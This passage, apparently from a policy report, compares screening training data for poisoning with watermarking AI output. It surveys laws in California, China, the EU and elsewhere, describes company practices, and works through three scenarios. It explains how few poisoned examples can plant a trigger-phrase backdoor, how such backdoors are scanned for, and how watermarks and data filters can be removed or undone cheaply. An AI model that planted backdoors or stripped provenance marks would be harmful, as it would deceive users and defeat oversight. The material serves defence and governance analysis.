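AB 853 also extends the duties to companies that distribute content and models. From 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and avoid knowingly removing it. Earlier audits found that platforms often failed to label AI-generated files, so these duties could make more difference to ordinary users than a stronger watermark. The EU's code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

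Also from 2027, websites that host downloadable models may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This puts some pressure on open-weight developers, even though users can still switch off the marking. SB 942 also requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the marking function.

California's AB 2013 has required developers of public generative AI systems to describe their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since 2022 and applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number and types of data points, and the dates of collection. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data, and whether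 the developer cleaned or changed them.

AB 2013 requires only disclosure. A developer could state that it removed duplicates and did nothing else, and it would still comply. The law requires only a high-level summary, so a buyer worried about poisoning would usually need to ask how the developer chose its sources and what its screening caught. The Attorney General can easily notice a missing description but would probably need internal records to prove that a published one was false. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

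AB 2013 faced its first major test in December 2025, when xAI sued to block it, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went ahead, but didn't settle whether it is constitutional. If xAI won on free speech, the ruling could also threaten other laws that require companies to publish facts about their data, but it would have less effect on a rule that required them to screen that data.

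### China: visible labels and sampling tests for data

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata. The metadata must identify the content as AI-generated and include the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. People can see a visible label without a detector, but cropping a picture or copying a text can remove it.

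Platforms have to check the metadata of uploaded files. If they find a hidden label, they tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader says the content is AI-generated, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they detect only other traces of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated. Unlike a single "AI" label, these three levels show users how strong the evidence is.

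A provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.

China has gone further than California in setting standards for the training data themselves. Three national standards, in force since 1 November 2025, cover the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, the security of data annotation, and basic requirements for generative AI services. Unlike the mandatory labelling standard, they are formally recommendations. But many services offered to the public have to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, which gives providers a strong reason to follow the standards.

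A 2024 technical document that preceded the standards describes such a data test. A provider should reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. It should then have people read at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole dataset, and at least 96% of those items must pass. Software should check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The provider also has to keep licences, collection records or contracts for its sources.

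These tests measure how much of the data contains prohibited material, which includes political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. They aren't designed to find backdoors. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, a random sample of 4,000 would contain one of them only about once in 10,000 tries. Software that scanned a tenth of the data would process about 25 of them, but it might not flag them as harmful. The source records would be more useful for tracing poison after it was found.

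In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of more than 540,000 items in a campaign over unlabelled AI content. The labelling rules therefore have consequences for people who post such content, but the totals are not enough to work out what share of unlabelled material the authorities found or how many labels they judged wrongly.

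### India and South Korea

India's rules for online platforms, amended in February 2026, cover synthetic audio and visual content but not text on its own. Services that create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, add permanent metadata or another identifier. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that does not comply risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. India has no comparable requirement to screen training data for poisoning. A government committee's 2025 proposal on AI training dealt instead with payment for copyrighted works.

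South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Providers must tell users when a service uses generative AI and label its output, with clearer labels for realistic deepfakes. A machine-readable mark can be enough for some output if the provider also informs the user. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. For high-impact uses, such as medical care or loan decisions, the operator must also be able to explain the system's results and give an overview of its training data, as far as technically possible. This is mainly a disclosure duty, although these operators must also manage risks more generally.

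### The United States: no general federal duty

No US federal law generally requires AI companies to mark their output, publish a description of their training data, or screen that data for poisoning. The NSA's joint guidance on data security is voluntary. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim doesn't need to prove that an image is AI-generated, so the duty applies whether or not the image has a mark.

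In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, the Commerce Department must also identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel disclosures in ways that may violate the First Amendment. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a company that serves Californians still has to comply with SB 942 and AB 2013 unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

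## Choosing how much to rely on each defence

In most of the world, companies can legally decide how much to spend on securing their training data and how much on marking their output. The choice depends first on the harm a company wants to prevent, but the two defences also differ in how well people can check and repair them, and in how reliable they are.

| | Input-side controls | Output marks |
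|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Poisoned models, dangerous knowledge | Deepfakes, machine text passed off as human |
| Who bears the cost | The developer pays; customers suffer if it skimps | The provider pays; wrongly accused writers suffer from errors |
| Can an outsider check the work? | Hardly, without the data or the weights | Often for images and audio, rarely for text |
| How failure shows | Often not until somebody uses the trigger | In a test of new output, but not to an ordinary reader |
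| Adding it after release | Only through more training | Easy on a hosted model, unenforceable on downloaded weights |
| Dependence on others | Data suppliers and the base model's developer | Whoever owns the watermark and runs the detector |

Both defences can require few extra resources. The *Deep Ignorance* filter added less than 1% to the computation for one model. OpenAI tells business customers in its guidance page *EU AI Act* that they can carry its marks forward "without additional investment". The commercial incentives differ more. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that providers often want to let customers create pictures with no sign of being artificial, so marking can reduce sales. Screening training data is less likely to put customers off, but they can't see it, so a careful developer gets little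 credit.

Text watermarks are hard to verify even for the businesses that depend on them. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the operator of a small European game asked whether the text it bought from Google had a watermark. A Google representative said that it didn't and that Google had no plans to add one, but later corrected this and said the text was watermarked. The customer couldn't have caught the mistake, because Google has no public tool for checking this text. Another poster noted that the EU's guidelines let a business rely on its supplier's mark only if detection is also available.

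A provider can start watermarking a hosted model's output at any time, as Anthropic did with models as old as Claude Opus 3, although text the model wrote earlier stays unmarked. A developer that discovers poison in its pretraining data has no remedy this easy.

Watermarking can also make one company dependent on another. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for images and audio, so a removal method that works on SynthID could affect both companies' output. Srinivasan raises the longer-term question of who would keep a detector running if its provider went out of business. A signed dataset doesn't need such a service, because anyone with the files and the public key can check the hashes.

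### Where companies apply marks

The 2025 survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues is a useful baseline because it predates the EU's marking duty. They generated pictures with 50 popular systems and looked for metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. They found some kind of mark on pictures from 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their pictures.

| Kind of system | Systems with some mark |
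|---|---|
| Developer's own model in its own product | 8 of 10 |
| Another developer's model, reached online | 6 of 15 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Undisclosed model under the seller's own brand | 3 of 15 |

The true share may have been higher, because the researchers could test only for watermarks that had a public detector. Even so, the gap between the first row and the others is large. Companies that built both the model and the product usually marked their pictures, but those marks were often missing from products that other companies built on the same models.

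Since the survey, OpenAI has added a watermark to the signed metadata in its images, including those that other businesses generate through its API. Black Forest Labs, whose open models powered many of the surveyed tools, has signed the EU's code. Nearly all the test files in the September 2026 platform audit had machine-readable signals, but they came from too few tools to show whether small apps, many of which didn't mark their output in 2025, now do.

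In August 2026, Google began letting users remove its visible watermark but kept the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). This suits customers who want a clean picture, but viewers then need a detector or a platform label to learn that the picture is synthetic.

For text, the leading companies have chosen different policies:

| Company | Which text has a watermark |
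|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from supported Claude models worldwide, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; API text from some models, anywhere, if the customer switches it on |
| Google | Gemini text, including text from the API, according to its forum staff |

*Provenance, Not Proof*, from the United Nations University, suggests that Anthropic marks text worldwide because one system is simpler and cheaper to maintain than two. That is plausible, but OpenAI's regional rollout shows that running two systems is feasible. Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying that the regional approach gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Under this approach, a long, unedited ChatGPT answer generated in the United States would normally have no watermark, so a negative result from OpenAI's detector would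 provide almost no information about the text's origin.

According to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta has labelled AI content on its platforms under a policy announced in February 2024, and has released a research demo that checks whether a picture came from Meta AI. PPC Land explains that by signing the code, Meta committed to adding both signed metadata and a watermark to pictures from its Muse Image model. Mistral has also signed. Pictures from its Le Chat assistant had C2PA metadata in the 2025 survey, and Mistral has since published its TextOrca method for text, though this doesn't show that its products use the method.

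DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance were not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. Their output may still be marked, because China has its own labelling rules. But those rules don't require watermarks, so a European newsroom can't rely on being able to detect a passage copied from a Chinese chatbot.

### What companies disclose about securing their data

Companies disclose much less about how they protect their training data. OpenAI publishes the summaries of training content that the AI Act requires and lets EU customers request model documentation, but its guidance page doesn't mention screening for poisoned data. Anthropic has published research on poisoning and filtering, and Microsoft on scanning for backdoors, but customers can't learn from these experiments which checks a commercial model's data went through. Olmo 3 is a rare exception because its training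 data is public.

A customer comparing suppliers could ask each one to plant known poisoned examples in a copy of its data and report how many its screening caught. A supplier can report this number without revealing the data, and it would be more useful than a general assurance that the supplier takes data security seriously.

### Do auditors pay too much attention to outputs?

In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a policy article from the University of Southampton, Alistair Sackley argues that current safety audits examine what a model produces and neglect the data that shaped it. He says Britain has no standard for what counts as a trusted training dataset and no single body responsible for the problem. The technology department leads on AI safety, the National Cyber Security Centre leads on security, and the national research funder pays for data infrastructure.

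Sackley is right that an audit of outputs can miss a backdoor, because the auditors probably won't use the trigger. But he goes too far in saying that poison is almost impossible to detect once a model has learned it. Microsoft's scanner found most of the simpler backdoors it was tested on, although it needs the model's weights. The 250 documents he cites were also enough to make a model produce gibberish, but not to corrupt a military or medical system in a way useful to an attacker.

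A British certification scheme would still be worthwhile if it certified that a developer knows who supplied its data, checks the data's hashes before training, and catches a reasonable share of planted test examples. Inspectors can confirm these things, but they can't confirm that billions of documents contain no poison.

### The case for requiring marks now

The European Commission presents its code as a "streamlined, predictable and legally certain pathway" to compliance with the marking duty. About half of the early signatories were small or recently founded companies, which the Commission takes as a sign that the code helps businesses of every size. However, signing costs little, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much compliance costs.

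Starting with marks is also practical, because companies can add them now and an inspector can test them through an ordinary account. But regulators and buyers may then concentrate on what is easy to test. A hospital or bank assessing whether a model is safe should give no weight to compliance with the marking rules.

Google signed the code but objected to parts of the approach. Massin, who heads its government affairs work with the EU institutions, warns that more regulatory complexity could hurt Europe's competitiveness and that many overlapping labels would confuse people. The second concern applies more to visible labels than to hidden marks. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* explains that readers don't see a machine-readable mark, and that it is largely up to whoever publishes the content to turn the mark into a visible notice. A regulator could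 require hidden marks on everything and visible labels only on realistic fakes, which is roughly what the EU has done.

Google's complaint about complexity is more convincing when applied to checking content. A newsroom may have to run several companies' detectors on one picture, and the code gives companies until February 2027 to make the detectors work together. More coordination between companies would help, even if it meant more detailed rules.

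In *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI objects that provenance is "a nascent field" and asks for the code to remain flexible. Its own test results support this view for text, where replacing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%, but much less so for images, where watermarks survive most ordinary handling. Regulators could reasonably be strict about images now. For text, they could require only published test results, broken down by length and subject, until they know what a good text watermark can achieve.

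### Do marks catch only the honest?

Sceptics say that anyone with a reason to deceive will remove the watermark or use a model that doesn't add one. United Nations University cites an attack that could remove or forge earlier text watermarks more than 80% of the time, for under $50. SynthID-Text resisted the forgery attack better, but determined people have other options, including open-weight models.

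The sceptics are largely right about determined attackers, but much AI content comes from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. Someone who reposts a fake picture, for example, may believe it is real. Srinivasan suggested in 2024 that watermarking could realistically aim to identify most content from popular models, but would be of limited use where the stakes are high. Both judgements still look sound. A platform that labels millions of pictures can benefit from watermarks even if it misses some. An election authority investigating one suspicious recording can't rely on a missing watermark to show that the recording is genuine.

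Like output watermarking, screening training data is weak against a careful attacker. But a developer can also choose its suppliers and refuse data from unknown ones, whereas a newsroom checking for watermarks can't choose which model a forger uses.

United Nations University points out that Anthropic states the limits of its watermark on a help page, but a professor, employer or judge who acts on a result may never have read it. Showing the limits next to every result would help. Institutions also need a rule against penalising anyone on the basis of a watermark alone.

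### A hospital fine-tuning a model on contractors' data

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads nurses' notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. Four contractors each write 3,000 training examples. The worst outcome is a model that performs well in tests but rates patients as less urgent whenever a particular phrase appears in their notes.

The hospital should put nearly all of its effort into the input side. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, 20 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a simple backdoor, and 90 would be only 3% of one contractor's work. The hospital should therefore:

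1. Have each contractor sign its files, and record which contractor wrote every example.
2. Use a language model to read all 12,000 examples, and have clinicians review those it flags.
3. Have clinicians also read a random sample from each contractor.
4. List phrases that are common in one contractor's examples but rare in the others', insert them into test cases, and see whether the model's advice changes.
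5. Run the model alongside the existing procedure before its advice affects any patient.

The size of the random sample depends on how few poisoned examples the hospital wants to be able to detect. If 90 of a contractor's 3,000 examples are poisoned, a clinician who reads 100 has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 20 are poisoned, the clinician would have to read about 420 for the same chance, or 1,680 across all four contractors. At two minutes each, that is 56 hours of reading, a small amount of work for a tool that could delay urgent care. But clinicians may not recognise a poisoned example when they see it, because a slightly wrong urgency rating can look like an honest mistake. They should therefore look for patterns in each contractor's mistakes as well as judging each example.

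The hospital can't inspect the base model's pretraining data, so if two models perform about equally well, it should prefer one whose weights it can scan, or one whose developer will document how the data was sourced and screened. It should also keep the unmodified base model and store each contractor's files separately, so that it can remove one contractor's files and fine-tune again.

An output watermark would add very little. A one-line urgency rating is too short to hold a reliable signal, and the hospital can tell from its own records which ratings came from the model.

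The remaining risks are a trigger based on meaning, such as a certain combination of symptoms, and a backdoor already in the base model. The phrase test would probably miss both. A nurse or doctor should therefore make the final decision, and the hospital should regularly check a sample of patients whom the model rated as low priority. If the hospital can't provide that supervision, it shouldn't use the model for triage.

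### A company selling an image generator in the EU

A small company wants to sell an app that makes advertising pictures. Its most likely problems are that customers will use the app to make deepfakes, and that its pictures will reach the public without the marks EU law requires. The company should therefore put more of its effort into marking than the hospital should.

If the company uses OpenAI's API, the pictures arrive with signed metadata and a watermark. The company then has to make sure its own software doesn't destroy either one when resizing, converting or compressing the pictures. It should test the final files that customers download, in every format it offers. If it finds the watermark in all 1,000 test pictures from one format, the true rate of missing watermarks for similar pictures is probably below 0.3%.

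The company can run these tests with OpenAI's checking service, but the service has strict rate limits, so it suits regular sampling better than checking every sale. The service reports signed metadata as detected only if OpenAI issued it. If the company edits a picture and signs new metadata in its own name, it should also check the file with a general C2PA tool and tell customers which tool to use.

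A company that runs an open-weight model has to add both defences itself. It should first check whether its software already watermarks images, because adding a second watermark could erase the first. In the 2025 survey, six systems had a watermark from an open-source library that their providers hadn't disclosed.

Watermarks won't stop customers from making illegal pictures. If the company trains its own model, it should remove explicit adult images from the training data, since a business that sells advertising pictures hardly needs them. If it uses another developer's model, it should ask what that developer removed, then add its own checks on requests and finished pictures. These safeguards also matter for complying with the EU's ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes.

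The company can reasonably offer pictures without a visible logo as long as it keeps the hidden marks in place. Its customers may still have to label realistic fakes when they publish them, and the app should remind customers of this when they download a picture.

Someone could still remove the marks deliberately, or erase them by accident with another AI editing tool. A platform might also fail to show a label even when the marks are intact. If privacy rules allow, the company should keep fingerprints of its pictures so that it can recognise them after the marks have gone. Fingerprints may also fail after heavy editing, so the company should never promise buyers that a picture will always be traceable.

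### A laboratory releasing an open-weight model

A laboratory that publishes a large language model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so it should do most of its defensive work on the training data before release. It should filter out text that would help somebody make a weapon and screen the rest for poisoned examples. It should also publish signed hashes of the weights so users can recognise an altered copy.

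Filtering is worthwhile but shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. Attackers who already have the text that was filtered out could undo the effect of one published filter for under $100. Before release, the laboratory should therefore have specialists attack the model through fine-tuning and prompts, using material an attacker could realistically collect. If the model would then give dangerous help to a novice, the laboratory should keep the weights private, even if the model behaved well before the attacks.

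Offering the model through a hosted service for a few months before releasing its weights would also be sensible. Outside testers could look for backdoors and recoverable knowledge while the laboratory could still correct or withdraw the model. This delays the benefits of open weights, such as independent research and private use, but a short delay does much less harm than permanently releasing a dangerous model.

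Marking deserves a small share of the effort. The laboratory should include watermarking software with the release and switch it on by default, mainly to help honest companies that build products on the model. The European Commission lets model developers sign the provider section of its code of practice, even though the legal duty to mark outputs applies only to complete systems. But the default can easily be lost once others build on the model. None of the five popular open image models that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested on Hugging Face produced marked pictures in 2025.

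The laboratory also couldn't use one detector to check text from every company that runs a model, because each company chooses its own key with the open-source version of SynthID-Text. A mark trained into the weights could avoid this problem, but the laboratory should add one only if it passes the retraining tests described earlier.

If a laboratory discovers a backdoor after releasing a model's weights, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it can't make anybody install the correction. It also can't recall dangerous knowledge that its filter missed. A laboratory that isn't prepared to accept those two risks should sell access to the model and keep the weights private.
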